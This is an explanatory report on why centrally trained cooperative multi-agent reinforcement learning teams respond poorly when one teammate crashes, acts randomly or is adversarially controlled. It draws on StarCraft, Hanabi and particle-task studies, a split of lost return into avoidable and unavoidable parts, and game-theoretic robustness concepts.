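# Why centrally trained cooperative policies are brittle to a deviating teammate

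## Teams that learn together and act apart

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to do one job, and the whole team receives a single reward for how well the job goes. An agent can be any program that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as the controller of a drone, a warehouse robot or a unit in a computer game. Most commonly, the agents first learn together, usually in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use everything that any of them observes. They then work separately, and each acts only on its own observations.

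### Policies and returns

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation and takes an action at every time step, and the environment gives it a numerical reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next action, or to a probability for each possible action. In current systems this rule is usually a neural network. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, normally discounted so that a reward arriving $t$ steps later counts only $\gamma^t$ as much, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Learning means changing the policy to increase its average return.

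*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes in detail the two main ways to train a policy. Value-based methods estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q-value. Policy gradient methods change the policy network directly, making an action more probable when it turned out better than expected. Many of them also train a second network, called the critic, to estimate the expected return, and the policy network is then called the actor. Both kinds of method base their estimates on experience, so the quality of those estimates is limited by the range of situations that came up during training.

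### The model of a team

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Researchers in this field often use a battle from the strategy game StarCraft II in which five marines fight as a team against six. The *state* is the true situation, including the position and health of every unit on the map. Each marine receives only a *local observation* of what lies within a fixed distance, and can keep a history of its past observations and actions. All five choose an action at the same moment, and their choices together form the *joint action*. The state and the joint action determine the next state, possibly with some randomness, and one *shared reward* for the whole squad.

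Written out, a Dec-POMDP consists of $n$ agents, a set of states with a starting distribution, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the probabilities of each observation, a reward function $R$ and the discount $\gamma$. A solution is a *joint policy* $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$, the collection of all the agents' individual policies, and the aim is to find the one that maximises

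$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t = (a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t})$ is the joint action. Agent $i$ draws its action $a_{i,t}$ from $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is its local history. The subscript $\pi$ on the expectation means the average is over episodes in which every agent follows its part of the joint policy.

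Policies need the history because one observation can leave out a lot. Amato points out that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. Memory also makes the problem much larger. Finding the best policy for one agent that can observe the full state takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. For a Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon, the same task is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the worst case grows doubly exponentially, and no known learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach the global optimum. The teams in the experimental literature therefore have joint policies that score well, but usually nobody can show that they are the best.

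### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Under centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), agents learn with access to shared information, then each acts only on its own observations. Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that the term has no formal definition. He counts as "centralised" anything that training uses but the agents lack during execution, such as the true state, the other agents' policies or a joint value estimate.

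In a typical training run, the whole team starts by playing an episode with untrained policies. Each agent already chooses its actions from its own local history, because it will have to do so after training. Meanwhile, the learning algorithm records every agent's observations and actions, the shared reward and often the simulator's true state. It uses this pooled record to estimate the team's expected return, then uses the estimate to adjust every agent's network. The team plays again with its new policies, and the cycle repeats many times. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained for ten million time steps on most of their tasks and for ten billion on the card game Hanabi.

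After training, the agents no longer use the pooled record or the joint estimate. Each agent keeps a policy network (or a Q-value network for choosing actions) and its own history. It has no explicit description of its teammates' policies, and it usually stops learning. Whatever it learned about them is implicit in the network's weights, which favor actions that worked well with those teammates in training.

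A single controller for the whole team needs fast and reliable communication at run time, and it must choose from a very large number of joint actions. In the StarCraft battles, an agent has six basic actions plus one attack for each enemy. Ten marines facing eleven therefore have up to 17 actions each, which makes 170 options if each marine is considered separately but about two trillion joint actions if they are considered together. Each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions again. Decentralised policies avoid that search when the agents act, and they can run when agents cannot communicate.

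Shared information in training makes up for some of what the separate agents lack. The true state can help the algorithm work out why a battle went badly when no single marine observed the reason. Shared information also helps with teammates who change as they learn. The other four marines are part of each marine's surroundings, so those surroundings keep shifting during training. Charging may work while the others hold back and stop working once they charge too. An estimate based on everyone's actions can separate these cases, which an estimate based on one marine's experience mixes together.

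There are two main families of CTDE algorithms. *Value decomposition* methods learn a team value built from one value function per agent, so that each agent can later pick the action with the highest value under its own function. VDN (value decomposition networks) adds the separate values up, and QMIX combines them more flexibly. *Centralised critic* methods, such as MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, train a critic on the joint information and use it to improve one actor per agent. Only the actors are used after training. MAPPO and HAPPO build on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can move a policy. HAPPO updates the agents one after another and gives each its own network, whereas MAPPO commonly uses one network for all of them.

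### Independent learning

The simplest alternative to centralized training is *independent learning*, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own experience without accounting for its teammates. The most common version is independent PPO (IPPO), where each agent's critic estimates value from local history only.

An agent that ignores its teammates still depends on them. Amato works this through for Q-learning, where an independent learner's Q-values are averages over the other agents' actions, weighted by how often they took them in training. If the others had fixed policies, the agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem, and solving it would give a *best response*, the policy that earns the most given what the other agents do. With different teammates, the same action in the same local history could have a quite different value.

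The line between CTDE and independent learning is also blurry. In the research literature, independent learners nearly always learn at the same time, from episodes they produced together. Peshkin and colleagues showed in 2000 that for policy gradients this is equivalent to using a central learner, because the gradient of the team's return splits into one gradient per agent. In Amato's account, methods with centralised critics and methods with local ones are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions and often score about the same in practice, with the centralised version sometimes worse. Standard IPPO also shares network weights between agents, which makes it a CTDE method under his broad definition. Tessera and colleagues trained both IPPO and MAPPO without shared weights. In two-player Hanabi, the median difference between paired runs was about 1.3 points in favour of IPPO, although MAPPO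 had extra information. So a failure in CTDE teams does not by itself show that the centralised part of training caused it.

### The test environments

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of simulated tasks, and they differ in what an agent can observe about its partners.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents SMAC, a set of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each unit and the game's built-in scripted AI controls the enemy. Rashid and colleagues had already tested their algorithm on battles of this kind in *QMIX* (2018). Teams range from two units to 27. An agent observes units within a distance of nine but can shoot only within six, so it has to move before it can fight. The full state is available only in training. The usual measure is the share of battles won, while the default reward counts damage, kills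 and a bonus for victory. Agents can observe only living teammates within range, so they can't tell a dead teammate from a distant one, which matters a good deal when a teammate is missing or misbehaving.

Ellis and colleagues found in 2023 that a team can win on many SMAC maps with a fixed sequence of actions that ignores what the agents observe, and they redesigned the maps in response. Tessera and colleagues examined the same concern in SMAX, a lightweight imitation of SMAC that does not need the game engine. Agents with memory did better than agents without it on all twelve maps, so at least some of the hidden information was worth remembering. The two findings are compatible because a fixed sequence of actions can be enough to win on a map where a policy with memory still learns to score higher.

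Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players who hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's hand except their own. The team tries to build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of a few hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. Because hints are scarce, good players read more into a hint than its literal content, which works only if the player giving the hint and the player receiving it interpret it the same way.

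In Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game in 2019, two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They carry ingredients to a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it, and they share the reward for every delivery. Some layouts are so cramped that the cooks block each other. In the forced coordination layout, a counter separates them, and neither can finish a soup unless the other passes items across it. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen in the original version, so trouble with an unfamiliar partner cannot come from an unseen part of it, but neither cook knows what the other will do next. A later version, Overcooked V2, hides some information from the players.

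The particle environments are the simplest, with dots moving on a flat surface among landmarks. In Simple Spread, the agents must cover different landmarks with no channel for messages. In Speaker-Listener, one agent knows the goal but cannot move, and it has to guide a second agent through a channel only three numbers wide. In Simple Reference, two moving agents each know the other's goal and share a wider channel. Tessera and colleagues audited 37 scenarios and found that memory raised returns in only 16. Despite their simplicity, the particle tasks were the only group in which every scenario required both memory and coordination. In Overcooked and Hanabi, memory gave no significant advantage with the algorithms they tried, so a high score there need not mean that the agents keep track of what their partners have been doing.

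Suppose a squad of five marines has finished training and wins nearly all its battles. Then one starts to act differently, because of a fault or an attacker, or because someone has replaced it with an agent from another training run. The other four keep running the networks they learned with the original teammate, and they receive no message that anything has changed.

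## How much of a team's loss comes from brittle teammates

The four marines that still behave normally may lose for two reasons. They have one fewer useful squadmate, so they might lose even if they played perfectly from then on. They may also respond badly, for instance by following the deviating marine as it walks away from the fight. A fall in the win rate combines both effects, but only the bad responses count as brittleness.

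### Kinds of deviating teammate

A *deviating teammate* is a team member that acts differently from the policy its partners were trained with, for any reason. Deviations vary in how far they depart from normal behaviour and in whether anyone intends harm.

The mildest case is occasional noise, where the member follows its usual policy $\pi_i$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other policy with probability $\varepsilon$. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 when all the agents deviated together and to 0.2 when only one did. The other policy was random, harmful one step at a time, or trained to do as much damage as possible. The study also disturbed observations and the environment, and ran 82,620 experiments in total with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on robot hands, quadrotors,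 traffic lights and power grids. Tuning a team for normal cooperation also helped it under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew, so a good ordinary score is weak evidence of how a team will do when a member goes badly wrong.

A member can also freeze or act at random for the whole episode, which Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) call a crash in *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*. In their model, each agent has the same probability of crashing at the start of an episode. A crash is not malicious, but it leaves nothing useful of the member's original behaviour.

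A competent teammate whose habits differ from the team's poses a different kind of problem, because it would do well with the right partners. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) defines a teammate as competent if the team can reach at least some chosen return $K$ when the other members respond to it as well as possible.

Finally, an attacker can optimise a member to hurt its own team. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) study the hard case in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, where any one member may act in an arbitrary, worst-case way and the others don't know which one. They prove that a most harmful deviator exists for any fixed set of teammates. When its teammates are fixed, the deviator faces an ordinary single-agent problem, as it does when finding a best response, but its aim is to do the most harm.

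### Splitting the lost return

Suppose that member $i$ of a trained team $\pi$ starts to follow a policy $d$, while the others keep their trained policies $\pi_{-i}$. The team's return falls from $J(\pi)$ to $J(\pi_{-i}, d)$. To find out how much of this the teammates could have prevented, define

$$B(d) = \max_{\sigma_{-i}} J(\sigma_{-i}, d),$$

which is the highest return that any set of teammates could earn alongside $d$ while acting on their own local histories. Teammates who achieve it are playing a best response to $d$. The lost return then splits into two parts:

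$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{-i}, d) = \underbrace{J(\pi) - B(d)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{B(d) - J(\pi_{-i}, d)}_{\text{avoidable}}.$$

The avoidable part can never be negative, because the maximum is taken over a set that includes the trained policies. The unavoidable part can be negative if the deviator is better than the member it replaced, or if training stopped short of the best joint policy, because well-adapted teammates could then earn more with $d$ than the original team did.

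Wang and colleagues call the avoidable part of the loss *cooperative regret*, but they define it for one trained agent among unfamiliar teammates rather than for several trained agents with one deviator. Dividing the whole loss into avoidable and unavoidable parts is this report's approach, not a standard measure in the field.

The definition of $B(d)$ assumes the teammates have a response fitted to this particular deviator from the first step, which no real policy can always manage. Wang and colleagues show why with a small example. Two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment, and they succeed only if they grab different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. An agent that does not know which partner it has must fail with at least one of them some of the time, although an informed agent would succeed with both. Any figure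 for avoidable loss therefore depends on what the teammates could have known.

### A game with three actions

Both points show up in a game small enough to solve by hand. Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the chosen row and column:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best payoff is 2, which the agents get if both play action 1 or both play action 2. These two conventions are incompatible, so mixing them greatly reduces the team's payoff. Action 3 gives a payoff of 1 whatever the partner does. Suppose training has taught both agents to play action 1, and then one deviates while the other keeps playing it.

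| What the partner does | Return with the trained teammate | Best achievable return | Unavoidable loss | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays action 1, as in training | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Plays at random a fifth of the time | 5/3 | 5/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Always plays at random | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Always plays action 2, and the teammate knows | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Always plays action 2, and the teammate must commit in advance | −2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

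When the partner chooses all three actions with equal probability, the trained teammate averages $(2 - 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3$. Switching to action 3 would guarantee 1, the best possible average against a random partner. Of the 5/3 lost, 1 was therefore unavoidable, and the teammate could have saved the other 2/3 by switching.

Action 1 remains the trained teammate's best choice when its partner is only occasionally random. If the partner plays at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise plays action 1, then action 1 earns $2 - 5\varepsilon/3$ on average, which beats the safe payoff of 1 until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.6. The team's score drops as soon as the noise starts, but below that threshold the loss is unavoidable, so none of it comes from brittleness in the teammate.

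If the partner instead switches to action 2, the return falls by 4, to −2. A teammate that knew about the switch could avoid the entire loss by also playing action 2, which restores the return to 2. A teammate that has to commit before it learns anything can guarantee only 1, by playing action 3. Mixing the actions at random does not help, since any weight on actions 1 and 2 lowers the average payoff across the partner's first two actions, and so lowers the worst case.

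Neither the size of the loss nor the deviator's behaviour against a fixed teammate shows whether the deviator is hostile. A partner from another training run may play action 2 because that is its convention. An attacker facing a teammate that always plays action 1 would also choose action 2, because no other action lowers the team's return more. The two behave differently only when the teammate adapts. If the teammate switches to action 2, the well-meaning partner keeps playing action 2 and the team earns 2 again, whereas an attacker would switch to action 1. Against an attacker who can react, the return that teammates can guarantee is a fairer standard than the return from the best response to the attacker's last action.

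The guarantee also lowers the return with a normal partner, because always playing action 3 earns 1 instead of 2. Whether it is worth this loss depends on how likely the partner is to deviate. If the partner plays action 2 with probability $p$ and action 1 otherwise, action 1 earns $2 - 4p$ on average, which is more than 1 when $p$ is below a quarter. An agent that sticks to its convention when sabotage is rare is therefore making a sensible bet, even though it looks as if it threw away a lot of return when sabotage does happen.

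A teammate that bets on its partner cooperating loses much less if it can observe the partner and adjust. If the same game is played for ten rounds, each agent sees the other's action after every round, and the partner always plays action 2, the trained teammate that never adjusts ends with −20. Always playing it safe gives 10. A teammate that starts with action 1 and copies its partner after the first mismatch loses 2 in the first round and earns 18 in the other nine, for a total of 16. With a normal partner, the same rule gives the full 20. Li, Guo and colleagues formalise this distinction. An *ex ante* robust policy maximises the expected return under a prior belief about who might be hostile, while an *ex interim* robust policy updates that belief from what the agent has observed. They prove that, in the limit of long episodes and under assumptions that include correct updating, the *ex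 interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* policy against the worst-case attacker.

### Taking over one member

Measurements on real teams began with Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), who believed their paper, *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, was the first study of cooperative teams under attack. They trained a QMIX team on the SMAC map 2s3z, where two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range, face an enemy force with the same units. They then took control of one Stalker, left the other four units running their trained policies, and played 500 games for each way of choosing the Stalker's actions.

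| How the Stalker acted | Average reward | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Always the action its own network rated worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| By a policy optimised to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

The abstract gives the normal win rate as 98.9%, which may be a typo and doesn't affect the result. Lin and colleagues also tried corrupting the Stalker's observations while letting it choose its own actions. The best version of this attack lowered the reward by 10.62, almost the same as the 10.65 from controlling the unit directly.

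The team lost 10.61 points of reward when a teammate followed the optimised policy, and 8.90 points when the teammate acted randomly. Random actions also accounted for nearly all of the lost victories, cutting the win rate to 3.4%, so the optimised policy could lower it only slightly further. The comparison between random and optimised deviations also matters for whether the failure is ordinary distribution shift.

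The drop from 99.8% to zero proves little about the other four units, because of what the Stalker did. Under the optimised policy, it walked away from its team at the start, hid until the others were nearly dead, and then approached the enemy and died. When it took the lowest-rated actions, it also hid, and was still alive at the end of the episode. Either way, four units fought five on a map designed to be even. The win rates fit two possibilities. Perhaps four units cannot win that battle, in which case almost all of the loss was unavoidable. Or perhaps a well-trained four could have won it often, since researchers regularly train squads to beat larger ones, such as five marines against six.

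The missing number, $B(d)$, could be estimated by keeping the hiding Stalker, retraining the other four units alongside it and measuring their win rate. If they won 40% of the battles, for example, then 40 of the 99.8 percentage points were avoidable and the remaining 59.8 came from fighting a unit short. Lin and colleagues did not run that comparison, but they observed that the Stalker sometimes drew some of its teammates away with it. This suggests that bad responses contributed to the loss, because the teammates could have stayed, even if four units may be unable to replace a missing fifth.

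Liu, McCalmon and colleagues extended the evidence to two algorithms and three tasks in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They changed only one compromised agent's actions, at anywhere from none to all of the time steps, without directly altering its teammates' observations. They tried several ways of choosing the harmful actions, both with and without access to the team's policies. The QMIX team played the SMAC map 3m, which has three marines on each side. Teams trained with MADDPG played two particle tasks. One was cooperative navigation (also called Simple Spread), with three agents and three landmarks. The other was physical deception, in which two agents know which of two landmarks is the target and must keep an opponent from working it out.

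The strongest attack cut the team's reward by 33% in cooperative navigation, by up to 86.6% in physical deception, and by up to 89.6% in StarCraft. The tasks can't be ranked by these percentages, because a percentage change depends on where a task's reward scale has its zero. Task-specific measures, such as win rate, are easier to interpret. On the StarCraft map 3m, the normal team won 95.5% of its battles. When one marine deviated on a quarter of its steps, the win rate fell to between 13.5% and 52.8%, depending on the attack. It was at most 14.4% when the marine deviated on half its steps, and zero when it deviated on every step.

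A marine can badly hurt its team while behaving normally three-quarters of the time, but this doesn't prove that its teammates are brittle. A small loss of firepower at the wrong moment can decide an even fight like 3m, and Liu and colleagues did not train replacement teammates to find out what was still winnable.

In cooperative navigation, the normal team occupied 1.61 of the three landmarks on average. If each agent contributed a third of that, two agents would still occupy about 1.07 without the third. With one agent deviating at every step, however, the average was between 0.49 and 0.69. The two normal agents therefore seem to have done worse than their usual share, although this rough estimate assumes equal contributions and ignores any physical obstruction by the deviator. The behaviour in one recorded episode fits the estimate. The compromised agent left its landmark just before a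 teammate reached one, and the teammate spent the rest of the episode standing between two empty landmarks, although going to either would have been better.

Liu and colleagues also describe an episode of the same task where the compromised agent heads away from the landmarks at once, and they judge that there is "not much room for the agents to recover". This loss is unavoidable because two agents cannot cover three landmarks. In physical deception, they blame the teammate, which went on exactly as before when the compromised agent abandoned its decoy position. They call this a robustness problem in MADDPG. Their results contain clear examples of both avoidable and unavoidable loss, but not the proportions, because they give no figure for how much a better response would have saved.

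### What better teammates can still earn

If another set of teammates earns a higher return with the same deviator, that return is a lower bound on $B(d)$, even if those teammates are not the exact best response. The difference between their return and the original teammates' return is avoidable loss.

Zhao and colleagues give the clearest case, a pair of agents on a ten-by-ten grid with two buttons. The team loses a point for every step and gains five for each button it touches, and the episode ends after 20 steps or once the team has touched both buttons. Each agent observes only its own position. A team trained with QMIX learned the efficient solution, with each agent taking the shortest path to the nearest button. When one agent crashed at the start and stayed frozen, the other touched its own button and then wandered until time ran out. In a team trained with crashes, the working agent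 went on to touch the second button too.

The working agent couldn't observe that its partner had frozen, but unlike the agent in the three-action game, it could guard against this without losing any return. It only had to head for the partner's button. If the partner is working, the episode ends when the partner reaches that button, and the steps the first agent has taken toward it don't lower the return. The trained agent gained nothing by not doing this, and hadn't learned to do it because its normal partner had never left a button for it to touch.

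Zhao and colleagues tested QMIX with and without crash training on four StarCraft maps, where crashed units acted at random. On the evenly matched map 3s5z_vs_3s5z, ordinary QMIX won 85.3% of battles when each unit had a 1% chance of crashing and 43.6% when the chance was 10%. The best crash-trained version won 88.0% and 51.7%. At the higher crash rate, crash training therefore recovered only about eight of the more than forty points that ordinary QMIX lost. The rest of the loss could be unavoidable, or the crash-trained team could itself be far from the best response.

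Such a comparison can easily mislead. On the map 3s_vs_5z, crash training raised the win rate from 56.9% to 79.2% at the 10% crash rate, but it also raised it from 67.0% to 88.6% at the 1% rate, where at most about three battles in a hundred include a crashed unit. Nearly the whole gain must therefore come from the team having become better at the battle in general. To isolate avoidable loss, the replacement teammates should be no better than the original ones when no teammate deviates.

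Li, Guo and colleagues came closer to that standard on the map 4m_vs_3m, where four marines fight three, so one hostile marine leaves an even fight. They added a network to MAPPO that uses each agent's own history to estimate which teammates are hostile, and trained the whole team against worst-case deviators. They then froze each trained team and trained a new attacker against it, taking over each marine in turn. Under attack, the adapted team stayed close to the maximum reward of 20, matching a team whose agents were told which member was hostile, while ordinary MAPPO and MADDPG teams scored far lower. When nobody deviated, the adapted team cooperated about as well as ordinary MAPPO.

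If the learned attacker was close to the worst possible one, a team that scores near the maximum against an attacker built to beat it should score at least that well against any other single deviating marine. So on this map $B(d)$ is close to the normal return, and nearly all of what the ordinary teams lost was avoidable. In the replays of a MADDPG team, the hostile marine moved down the map and two of its teammates went with it, which left the last one alone against three enemies. The conclusion that the loss was avoidable does not carry over to Lin and colleagues' map, 2s3z, because the team there lacks the spare marine it has on 4m_vs_3m.

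Two other results point the same way with less precision. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained teams while deliberately making members malfunction at critical moments. It reports gains in final performance of up to 116.7% in SMAC and 44.6% in Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents gather food together, though a relative gain looks big when the baseline wins few battles. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Reward Attribution Decomposition* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) swapped, added or removed StarCraft units without retraining. Its method, CollaQ, separates what an agent would do alone from what it does because of nearby teammates, and beat earlier methods by an average of 30% on these altered teams. CollaQ had also beaten them by 40% on the ordinary maps, so at least some of its advantage on altered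 teams is again general skill.

Making agents respond better to trouble does not always lower their return in normal play. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) reports several cases where robust training improved performance even in the training environment. On 3s_vs_5z, preparing for a small amount of uncertainty raised the win rate under changed conditions. Preparing for a large amount made the agents too cautious, and performance fell. An agent in the three-action game would similarly lose return if it played action 3 against a partner almost certain to cooperate.

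## Why training says little about an unexpected partner

In the two-button grid, the working agent could have covered for its frozen partner without any loss, but ordinary training did not teach it to. In general, the training objective $J(\pi)$ is an average over the episodes that the team itself produces, and a well-trained team rarely produces the situations that follow when one member behaves oddly. What the other members would do in those situations has almost no effect on the average, so the objective does little to determine it. Early training and the use of neural networks also influence this behavior, so it is not largely random.

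### What the gradient leaves alone

Amato defines the optimal joint policy by its value from the empty history, before any agent has acted or observed anything. A joint policy can therefore be optimal regardless of what it would do in histories the team never reaches from there. An *off-path state* is a situation the trained team never, or almost never, reaches when all members follow their policies. Each agent acts on its local history, so what matters for that agent is whether the team ever produces its current history.

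Policy gradient methods make the dependence explicit. Suppose agent $i$ stores its policy as a table with a score $\theta_{h,a}$ for each local history $h$ and action $a$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so that a higher score makes an action more likely. The derivative of the team's return with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{h,a}} = d^{\pi}(h)\;\pi_i(a \mid h)\;A^{\pi}(h,a).$$

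The first factor, the *visitation weight*, is the probability that the agent reaches $h$ when the whole team follows $\pi$, discounted for how late $h$ comes. The last factor, the *advantage*, is how much more the team earns on average if the agent takes action $a$ at $h$ instead of following its current policy there. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives the single-agent version, with states in place of histories. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the multi-agent gradient, which is again an average over the states that the joint policy visits.

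Because the factors multiply, a visitation weight of zero makes the derivative zero, however large the advantage is. Even if the agent's policy would lose the entire return at $h$, the update would leave its scores for $h$ unchanged. A centralised critic can estimate the advantage more accurately, but it doesn't help here because it learns from the same episodes and the visitation weight stays the same.

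Value-based methods have no such weight in their formula, but their training data has a similar effect. These methods correct a Q-value only when the situation appears in the stored episodes. In QMIX, sampling from those episodes weights each joint action by how often the agents took it (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020, *Weighted QMIX*).

Small weights slow learning long before they reach zero. In a two-state example from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), the agent at first spends 20% of its time in the second state. As it learns to prefer staying in the first, its share of time in the second falls to about one part in ten million, learning there almost stops, and the average reward stalls on a long plateau. They describe the objective as "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*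 proves that softmax gradient ascent reaches the best policy, but it avoids this problem by assuming a starting distribution that gives every state a positive probability, and it leaves open what happens otherwise. The two-button grid is far from meeting that condition, because Zhao and colleagues always started the agents and the buttons in the same places.

In Kakade and Langford's example, the neglected state affects the agent's ordinary return, so a better algorithm would score higher. But if a state arises only when a teammate misbehaves, acting well there adds nothing to $J(\pi)$ as long as nobody misbehaves. An algorithm can ignore that state and still maximise $J(\pi)$, so more computation or a better optimiser would not fix the problem.

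How rare these states are depends on the task. StarCraft squads often lose a unit partway through a battle they go on to win, so the survivors have plenty of experience fighting late in a battle with fewer members. They have much less experience with a teammate that is alive but useless from the start.

### Two policies with the same score

In a two-step game, a gatekeeper first either opens a gate or fails to. A runner who can see the gate then either heads for it or takes the long way round. The team earns 10 if the runner goes through an open gate, 0 if it runs into a shut one, and 6 if it takes the long way. A careful runner takes the long way when the gate is shut, while a hasty runner heads for the gate regardless.

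| | Gatekeeper opens the gate | Gatekeeper fails |
|---|---|---|
| Careful runner | 10 | 6 |
| Hasty runner | 10 | 0 |

Both joint policies are optimal, since no team can earn more than 10. When the gatekeeper fails, the best achievable return is 6, so either team must lose at least 4. The hasty runner loses another 6 that it could have avoided.

Now let $p$ be the probability that the gatekeeper opens the gate and $q$ the probability that the runner takes the long way when it finds the gate shut. If the runner always uses an open gate, the return is

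$$J = 10p + 6(1-p)q, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 6(1-p).$$

The factor $1-p$ is the probability that the runner finds the gate shut. If the gatekeeper fails half the time, the runner has a strong incentive to learn the long way. If it fails one time in a hundred, the incentive is only 0.06, and if it never fails, the incentive is zero. The gatekeeper always gains by becoming more reliable, because $\partial J/\partial p = 10 - 6q$ is positive for every $q$, and as it does, the runner learns less about what to do when the gatekeeper fails.

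In the two-button grid, for example, an episode ends as soon as the slower agent reaches its button. Once both agents know the short routes, this happens quickly, so neither experiences the long period after touching its own button that occurs when its partner is frozen.

Zhao and colleagues found a subtler case on a map they designed, where eight Stalkers fight three Stalkers and five Zealots. Eight working Stalkers win by attacking continuously, and the QMIX team had learned only that. When some units act at random, the rest should split into two groups. One should lure the short-range Zealots by hitting them and stepping back, while the other concentrates its fire on the enemy Stalkers. Normal training never required this tactic, so the team lacked a whole skill rather than making a single wrong choice.

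### What an optimal team owes to moves nobody makes

A joint policy is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can get a higher return by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Every optimal joint policy of a team is a Nash equilibrium, because if one agent could raise the shared return by changing its policy alone, the joint policy would not be optimal. But the other agents may still respond badly if one deviates anyway, since the condition only rules out gains from deviating. Both teams in the gate game are at a Nash equilibrium.

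Game theorists have stricter notions that do constrain those responses. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if the players' policies still form a Nash equilibrium from every later point in the game, including points that nobody reaches in normal play. This rules out the hasty runner, because at a shut gate it would do better to switch. In a typical Dec-POMDP, however, every Nash equilibrium is trivially subgame perfect, as *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) explains. A later point counts as a game of its own only if every player knows that play has reached it, and agents with private observations usually don't know this.

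The stronger notion of *sequential equilibrium* adds beliefs. In every situation, reached or not, each agent has a probability distribution over what may have happened and must act as well as possible given that distribution. This raises a difficulty that does not appear in the gate game, where the runner can see the gate. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions* proves that, before the last step, the best value of an action at a given history is undefined without an assumption about the policies that led there. An ordinary optimal policy assumes that everyone has followed the plan, so after a mistake it keeps choosing actions "as if no mistake ever happened". The paper defines values that remain correct after any past behaviour, but computing them takes time doubly exponential in the length of the episode. It does not address how one agent would detect another's mistake.

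Reinhard Selten's *trembling-hand perfection*, from 1975, addresses the same problem by assuming that every player makes every possible move with at least some tiny probability. An equilibrium passes the test if it is the limit of equilibria of these games as the probabilities shrink to zero. If the gatekeeper fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the careful runner earns $6\varepsilon$ more than the hasty one, so the careful runner is better for every positive $\varepsilon$ and the hasty policy fails the test.

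But trembles are independent, so a player who has just slipped is no more likely than before to slip again. Suppose the runner can also wait at a shut gate for a second attempt, which earns 9 if the gate opens and 0 if it doesn't. Waiting beats the long way whenever the gate opens with a probability above two thirds. A trembling-hand runner waits because it expects the gatekeeper almost never to slip, and it would also wait for a third or a tenth attempt on the same terms. Waiting is right if the gatekeeper slipped, but if the gatekeeper has broken down for good, the runner earns nothing, even though its policy passes one of the strictest standard tests in game theory.

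Computer scientists needed equilibria that tolerate faulty machines, and Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proposed a definition in 2006, which *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) summarizes. A joint strategy is *$k$-resilient* if no group of up to $k$ players gains by deviating together. It is *$t$-immune* if no player who sticks to the strategy is worse off when up to $t$ others deviate, and *$(k,t)$-robust* if it has both properties. A Nash equilibrium is the $(1,0)$ case, which guarantees no immunity.

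Halpern illustrates the gap with $n$ bargaining agents. Each earns 2 if all of them stay at the table. If any leave, the leavers get 1 and the agents who stay get 0. Staying is resilient against groups of any size, because nobody gains by leaving, but a single departure leaves everyone who stays with 0. Similarly, no group of members in an optimal team can gain by deviating, since the return is already at its maximum, but this does not protect the team if a member deviates for some other reason.

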